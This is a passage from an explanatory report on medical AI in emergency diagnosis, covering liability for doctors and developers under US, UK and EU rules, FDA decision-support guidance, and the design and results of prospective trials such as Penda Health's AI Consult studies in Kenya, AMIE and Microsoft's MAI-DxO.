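Some of the same researchers then tested whether blame depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they gave 282 people a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is roughly 11 points, so the effect is probably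 real but could be fairly small.

To protect themselves legally, doctors might want to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. But doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did better on some measures when GPT-4 answered first, so recording their opinion first may not be best for the patient.

Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong push radiologists to agree. Patients then have extra tests, which bring worry and expense. This problem could be worse for emergency doctors using o1, which lists up to five diagnoses, though none of these experiments tested a list. A doctor cannot investigate all five in every patient, but a lawyer could point in court to whichever one turned out to be right.

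*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) warns that juries may punish doctors after a bad outcome whether they accepted the AI's advice or overruled it. The dose experiments only partly support this. Doctors who received unusual advice gained little or nothing by rejecting it, but most participants were fairly lenient either way, and nearly all the average ratings were above 4, the middle of the scale.

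### Where the FDA draws the line

In the US, the FDA normally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

In the version dated 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) sets out four conditions, and software has to meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

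1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

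As used in the *Science* study, o1 would probably meet the first three criteria. It read written reports of scans, not the scans themselves, and the FDA generally treats single measurements of vital signs as information, not as a signal. One of the agency's examples of software it does not plan to police is very close to o1's task. That software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to produce a differential diagnosis, which a professional then reviews and finalises.

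The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency also expects automation bias to get worse when people have to act urgently. This probably makes o1 a regulated device at triage, but it might be exempt when it produces the same list for a stable patient on a ward the next morning.

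Rodman's error flag has a similar difficulty. The FDA's examples of devices include software that searches a patient's record for signs of a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. A flag that warned a doctor about a possible dissection would be hard to distinguish from such software.

The FDA relaxed one rule in January. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that software previously had to offer several options to be exempt from the device rules. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules when software gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

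How the software is regulated depends on what its maker intends it to do. A doctor who pastes a triage note into an ordinary chatbot may be using it for a purpose its developer never submitted for regulatory review, and the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine.

FDA review can also affect lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route, protects a device maker from many claims under state law. A 1996 ruling gave no such protection to devices the FDA had cleared because they were similar to existing ones. Most AI devices have taken that easier route. Developers of exempt software don't go through the review, so they have no approval to use as a defence.

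### State, UK and EU rules

State laws on medical AI mostly deal with narrower questions than who pays for a misdiagnosis. Texas allows doctors to use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Colorado's AI Act, as Etkin and Joralemon described it in June 2026, would require organisations using AI in important healthcare decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. That might help a patient harmed by a model's racial bias, but probably not the family in the chest pain case. Anderson said that Utah, where the prescription pilots are running, was considering shared liability.

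Under the UK cases *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. Overriding o1 would be fairly easy to defend today, since many responsible doctors do not use AI at all. Overriding a model would be harder to defend if it had a long record of being right more often than doctors. Even then, its average accuracy would not show whether the doctor had good reason to override it in a particular case, especially if only the doctor had examined the patient.

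The family of an NHS hospital patient would normally claim against the NHS trust, so the doctor has less at stake financially than an American doctor. The UK's strict product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software on its own. British medical device rules cover software intended for diagnosis and have no exemption like the American one.

The EU has gone further towards making developers liable. A new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* is roughly right that victims will not have to prove a specific defect in the algorithm, but they will still need evidence that the product was probably defective. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume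 it, and the company can then try to show otherwise.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) cautions that much depends on how each country applies the directive, and that a defective product, a failing hospital and a negligent doctor are separate legal questions. The doctor's position remains uncertain. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that doctors must meet the standard of their specialty, but that no such standard exists yet for using AI. The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and so requires human oversight of them.

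### Authority without control

Emergency physicians want to keep the final decision on patient care. In October 2025 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) held a summit with eight other organisations in the specialty, and the participating organisations approved a joint statement in March 2026. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026) says that emergency physicians must "retain authority for patient care decisions". It also endorses "shared accountability among clinicians, vendors, and institutions" when AI influences what happens to a patient.

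The July 2026 version of ACEP's *Statement of Principles* says that AI "must" enhance clinical judgement and not replace it, where the earlier version said "should". Neither version explains how to share the accountability.

In some cases, medicine already gives doctors the power to decide without all of the blame. A surgeon decides which artificial hip to use, and the manufacturer is still liable if the hip is defective. The comparison is weaker for a language model, because even a model that does better than doctors will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily a defect.

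Harrison raises a more serious objection, that the power to reject the AI's advice is not a safety system on its own. If the doctor has no time to check a suggestion and cannot see how the model reached it, having a "human in the loop" may do little more than provide someone to blame when the model is wrong.

The evidence supports much of this criticism. The FDA doubts that professionals can check advice properly in an emergency, and doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. According to the juror studies, rejecting the advice also carries a legal risk. But a doctor in the chest pain case would still have some control, since they could examine the patient again or order a scan. The criticism is strongest when a hospital requires doctors to use a system and gives them too little time to question it.

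*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) uses a similar point to argue that developers should bear more responsibility. The learned intermediary rule protects developers on the assumption that the doctor is well placed to judge a product's risks. When a language model invents convincing evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to notice, so the reason for protecting the developer largely disappears.

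The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly argues, on behalf of doctors, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one side agrees to cover the other's legal costs.

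Two weeks later the association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies would be responsible for harmful errors caused by products they require doctors to use.

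The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from this protection, but the principle is reasonable because the developer knows more than the doctor about how a model fails, and the hospital decides where to install it. The danger is that a law might protect doctors before anyone else is made liable. If it shielded the doctor in the chest pain case while courts still treated o1 as advice and not as a product, the family might have no one to sue except the hospital. A developer could also state an intended use so narrow that hardly any emergency doctor would qualify for protection.

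### Statutes, test cases or contracts

Contracts are the quickest way to settle who pays. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will share some liability. But a small hospital may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company, and *Sampson* shows that a contract can leave a patient worse off.

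A test case could answer the questions that contracts can't, though probably not soon. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism. If the case reaches a judgment, it could help establish whether a developer is liable for medical advice its chatbot gives directly to the public. It would not settle who is liable when a doctor reviews the advice first. An appeal court could decide that only if a case like the chest pain one reached it without being settled.

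Legislation would be the clearest solution, because it could divide liability and make insurance compulsory before more patients are harmed. It could also require hospitals to record the model version, its output, and the doctor's opinion before and after seeing that output. Without those records, a court would struggle to tell whether the doctor made the mistake alone, copied it from the model, or gave up a correct opinion after the model disagreed.

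## What prospective trials must show, and what those run so far have shown

Nearly everyone who commented on the *Science* study wanted prospective trials, from its authors to David Reich, who thought the model was possibly "ready for prime time". These trials mainly need to test whether patients do better when their doctors have the model's advice. Old records can't show this, because the doctors who wrote them never saw the advice.

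Some of the best evidence so far comes from primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, a Nairobi-based clinic chain, uses a tool called AI Consult, which works much like the error flag that Rodman proposed. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the patient's record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested it in a randomised trial. Both studies are also useful guides to designing a trial for an emergency department.

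### Designing an emergency department trial

Several hospitals testing a tool that uses a current model to flag errors would first have to decide whether to randomise patients, doctors or shifts.

Randomising patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients, but each doctor would then treat some patients with the flag and some without it. After seeing the flag for aortic dissection twice, a doctor will probably start considering the condition in every patient, which would make the flag look less useful than it is. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning. Among clinicians who could see the warnings, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

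Randomising doctors keeps most of that learning in one group. But emergency patients often change doctors when a shift ends, and colleagues talk to each other. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians, and Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. A software error also briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were not supposed to have it.

A department could instead turn the flag on for some shifts, chosen at random, and off for others. Everyone on duty would work the same way, but patients who stayed into the next shift might get both kinds of care, and doctors would still carry what they had learned from the flag into shifts without it. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid most of this mixing, but the trial would need many hospitals to average out the differences between them.

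Randomising doctors seems best for an error flag, as long as each hospital has similar numbers in both groups. The researchers would count each patient in the group of the first doctor who saw them, even if another doctor took over. Any remaining contamination between the groups would usually make the benefit look smaller, so a positive result would still be believable.

Trial designers must next decide when the advice appears. To keep the two opinions independent, the doctor would enter a working diagnosis first, and the model would make its list without seeing it. The flag then has to arrive before the doctor acts. Penda initially considered running its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when a clinician finishes a section of the record,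 and got the average response time below three seconds. A reasoning model may need longer, which could matter for a patient in shock.

For doctors without the flag, the model would run in the background and record its warnings without showing them. Penda calls this "shadow mode". It lets researchers compare patients whose doctors saw a warning with similar patients whose doctors did not.

The main outcome should be serious missed diagnoses. Before the trial, the researchers would list the dangerous conditions that count and how quickly a doctor should recognise each one. Emergency physicians who didn't know which doctors had the flag would then review what happened to each patient over the next 30 days. The trial has to include patients who went home, and its researchers have to phone them, as the Kenyan researchers did on days 3 and 14, because the hospital may otherwise never learn that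 a patient died or went to another one.

The reviewers also need to check cases where the doctor and the model agreed. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study in Riyadh, a consultant reviewed only the patients whom GPT-4 and the emergency physician had triaged differently. If both had underestimated the same heart attack, the study would have counted that as agreement. Reviewing a random sample of all patients would catch some of these shared errors.

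Trials should also measure the time from arrival to essential treatment, such as antibiotics for sepsis, and the number of return visits and deaths. They should also count scans that found nothing, because a flag could prevent many misses simply by prompting a scan for everyone. In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues propose measuring the direction of a model's errors as well as its accuracy. This is sensible, since sending home a patient with a heart attack is far worse than keeping someone with acid reflux overnight.

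An independent safety board would review the results during the trial. The board in Kenya did a review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Researchers had to report deaths and other serious events to the board within 48 hours. An emergency department trial needs closer monitoring because its patients are sicker than those in the Kenyan trial, which excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. The board should also see every case in which a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis after a wrong flag, and the amount of harm that would stop the trial should be set in advance.

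Finally, the developer may replace the model partway through the trial. The simplest solution is a contract to keep one version available until the last patient has left hospital. If that is impossible, every doctor with the flag could switch to the new version on the same day, after it had been run on recent patients without doctors seeing its output. The comparison would still be fair, because the doctors without the flag would be working over the same period, but the overall result would be an average of two versions. A platform trial handles replacements better because it keeps a comparison group going and adds new versions as they come out, each with its own group of doctors.

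### How many patients it would take

Suppose emergency doctors miss something serious in 2% of patients, and the hospitals hope the flag will reduce this to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 0.02 and 0.015. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, or 21,600 in total.

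That would be enough if the trial randomised individual patients. A trial that randomises doctors needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. For this reason, Agweyu and colleagues multiplied the sample for their Kenyan trial by 1.5. They also allowed for losing track of 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the emergency trial needs about 36,000 patients. The Kenyan trial planned for about 90 patients per clinician, and at that ratio the emergency trial would need about 400 doctors.

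| Change the trial should detect | Patients, if randomised individually | Patients, if doctors are randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 4,600 | 7,700 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 36,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 109,500 | 182,500 |

Detecting half the improvement requires a trial almost five times as large. The last row is closer to the conditions of a trial that measures a rare outcome such as death.

The 76 patients in the *Science* experiment were too few to show whether the rate of serious misses was 2% or 1.5%, even if someone had followed them during treatment. A group that size would have about 1.5 serious misses on average at the higher rate and 1.1 at the lower. It would have none 22% of the time at the higher rate and 32% of the time at the lower, so even a result with no misses would do little to distinguish the two.

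Running the model silently in the control group could make the trial smaller, because only flagged patients would need to be compared. Suppose doctors without warnings miss something serious in 2% of all patients, and the model flags 10% of patients, who include half of those misses. The miss rate among flagged patients would then be 10%. If showing the warnings cut the overall rate to 1.5%, the rate among flagged patients would fall to 5%. Detecting that drop would take about 860 flagged patients, or about 8,600 patients in all, compared with 21,600 in the ordinary comparison.

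This shortcut works only if the flag makes no difference to patients who don't trigger it. Penda's clinicians learned to avoid red warnings, so over time the flagged patients in the two groups might no longer be similar. It would be safer to plan for the full number and treat the smaller comparison as an early indication.

### The two Kenyan studies

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Most were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

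Those effects are large, but the study did not clearly show that patients felt better as a result. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 40% of patients had follow-up data. OpenAI also funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits.

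The randomised trial had independent funding from the Gates Foundation, but OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two authors hold stock options in Penda. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for the same symptoms, unplanned care elsewhere, missed diagnoses, other safety events and deaths.

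Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures than the other group before the adjustment and fewer after it, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with more AI patients also had more treatment failures for other reasons, the raw totals would hide a benefit. An emergency department trial should therefore balance the groups within each hospital.

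The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, but its results make a very large one unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues write that measuring modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Reviewers rated the records of clinicians with AI Consult more highly. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high as for clinicians without it, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy text from the tool into their notes, so some of this improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

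The earlier study's figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many of the errors must therefore have made little difference within two weeks, perhaps because most of these illnesses get better anyway. Missed diagnoses are dangerous for more patients in an emergency department, so the same reduction in errors might help more there. But emergency physicians have much more training than clinical officers, so the tool may have fewer errors to catch.

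The tool did not appear to have caused any serious events. Reviewers checked 1,000 of its red warnings, rating 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time, so clinicians probably did not act fully on a lot of good advice.

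### AMIE and the urgent-care study

Google has tested AMIE, a medical system built on its Gemini 2.5 models that talks to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Beth Israel primary care practice had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and their clinician received a summary before the visit. Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman both worked on the study.

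AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its top three included it for 75%. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. In earlier tests with actors as patients, AMIE had matched primary care doctors and outperformed them in some respects, so those simulations may have slightly overstated its ability.

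The clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they made their own, so the two lists weren't independent. The study also had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether the chat improved care.

A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With only 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The same doctor spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes. This was sensible, but it means we can't know what patients would have done with the uncorrected advice. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and people whose main language wasn't English.

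A 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues, summarized in UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, was more favorable to AI. It looked back at 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. An AI program assessed each patient before the doctor did, and its recommendations matched the doctor's final ones in 56.8% of cases. In the rest, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher 64% of the time and the doctor's 36% of the time.

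The AI followed guidelines more consistently, while doctors did better when symptoms changed or the patient needed a physical examination. The AI's developer funded the study. UCSF CODEX points out that two different recommendations can both be reasonable. Because the study compared the AI with doctors, it does not show whether the doctors who had the AI's assessment made better decisions than they would have alone.

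### Studies in emergency departments

In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that helps nurses judge urgency. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These results come from real care and matter more to an emergency department than a diagnosis score. But the study evaluated the tool's introduction without randomisation, so other changes in the department may have contributed. The tool also helps decide who should be seen first, which is a different task from o1's.

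Some studies of language models in emergency departments have been very small. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* compared the model with doctors on taking a history, listing diagnoses, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. It covered much more of the job than the *Science* experiment did, but included only 32 patients. If serious misses occurred in 2% of cases, a group that size would more likely than not contain none. A study this small can show little more than that a trial is practical.

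A much larger study is registered at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, last updated in April 2026, it compares emergency doctors who see a language model's recommendations before deciding with doctors who do not. It aims to include 20,000 adults, close to the number in the sample-size calculation above, although the entry also includes an analysis of old records. The study is observational, so the two groups of patients may differ in other ways. Its main outcome is length of stay in the emergency department, which could fall because doctors reach the right diagnosis sooner or because they send people home too early. Data on return visits and missed diagnoses would help distinguish between these two explanations.

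### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published another study, from Microsoft, in which AI did better than doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) explains that the system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), simulates a panel of clinical experts. It works towards a diagnosis in steps, gathering more evidence as it goes.

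MAI-DxO has to choose what to request, which partly answers Yash Chavda's complaint that the machine is handed the information. It also addresses Allen Li's worry about needless tests, since the tests it chose had lower estimated costs than the doctors' tests, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

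EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the complex cases and 80% accurate on a separate set of emergency department cases. These scores aren't comparable with o1's 67% at triage, because the cases and the information available were different. The tests were also simulated, so no patient could get worse while waiting for a scan or be harmed by an unnecessary one, and no doctor had to decide whether to believe the system. Microsoft plans a hospital study. The evidence so far makes MAI-DxO a good candidate for a trial but does not show that it helps patients.

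### Can trials keep up with the models?

The main argument against waiting for trials is that their results are out of date when they arrive. Ethan Mollick made this point about o1, and the Kenyan trial is an even clearer example. It tested GPT-4o, and by the time *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, OpenAI had much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to reason better. Someone could fairly object that a modest result with GPT-4o is a poor reason to hold back a current model.

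However, the Kenyan timetable shows that the trial itself need not be slow. Penda introduced its current version of AI Consult in January 2025 and finished the staged roll-out on 18 April. The randomised trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks, from 22 April to 16 July. The researchers submitted their paper five months later, and the journal took almost six more months to accept it. Most of the delay came after enrolment ended, and researchers could shorten it by releasing the main results as soon as they had checked them.

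A trial in the emergency practice of 400 doctors would be harder to organise and would need funding for the follow-up calls and expert reviews. The model would be a small part of the expense, since in Kenya it cost about four cents per patient.

Trials can also show how clinicians respond to a model's advice. During the first month of Penda's roll-out, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached them, told them how they compared with colleagues, and asked respected clinicians to explain the tool. The number of uncorrected problems fell substantially, although the underlying model was still GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, argue that putting models into practice is now a bigger obstacle than making better ones. A stronger model would not automatically remove that obstacle, and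 doctors might come to trust it so much that they stopped noticing its rare mistakes.

A hospital shouldn't have to repeat a full trial for every update, but it does need some evidence about how doctors respond to the kind of tool it uses. Once a trial has shown that flagging dangerous conditions helps, the hospital could run each new version on recent patients without showing doctors the results, and check that it catches at least as many of these conditions without more false alarms. A new trial would be worthwhile if the model's errors changed noticeably or the tool started doing a different job, such as advising on who can go home.

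Running the model silently is also the best way to start, because the model can't mislead anyone who doesn't see its advice. This shows how many warnings doctors would get in a shift and how many would be wrong, but not whether doctors would act on them. It also raises an ethical problem if the model detects a probable aortic dissection that the doctor has missed. A doctor outside the study could review the most serious warnings within hours and contact the treating team, but in a trial this would also help the comparison group and make the benefit of the warnings harder to detect.

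After that, a hospital can introduce the flag in stages, but it should keep a comparison group, which Utah's prescription pilots lack. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, which allowed a fair comparison and took little more effort than choosing them some other way. A hospital could also introduce the flag one department at a time, in random order, until all had it. Researchers would then have to separate the flag's effect from other changes over time, such as a bad flu season.

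Introducing the tool while some doctors still work without it is probably the best compromise for an emergency department. Patients would not have to wait years for a tool that might help them, and the doctors without it would provide the comparison needed to find out whether it does more harm than good.
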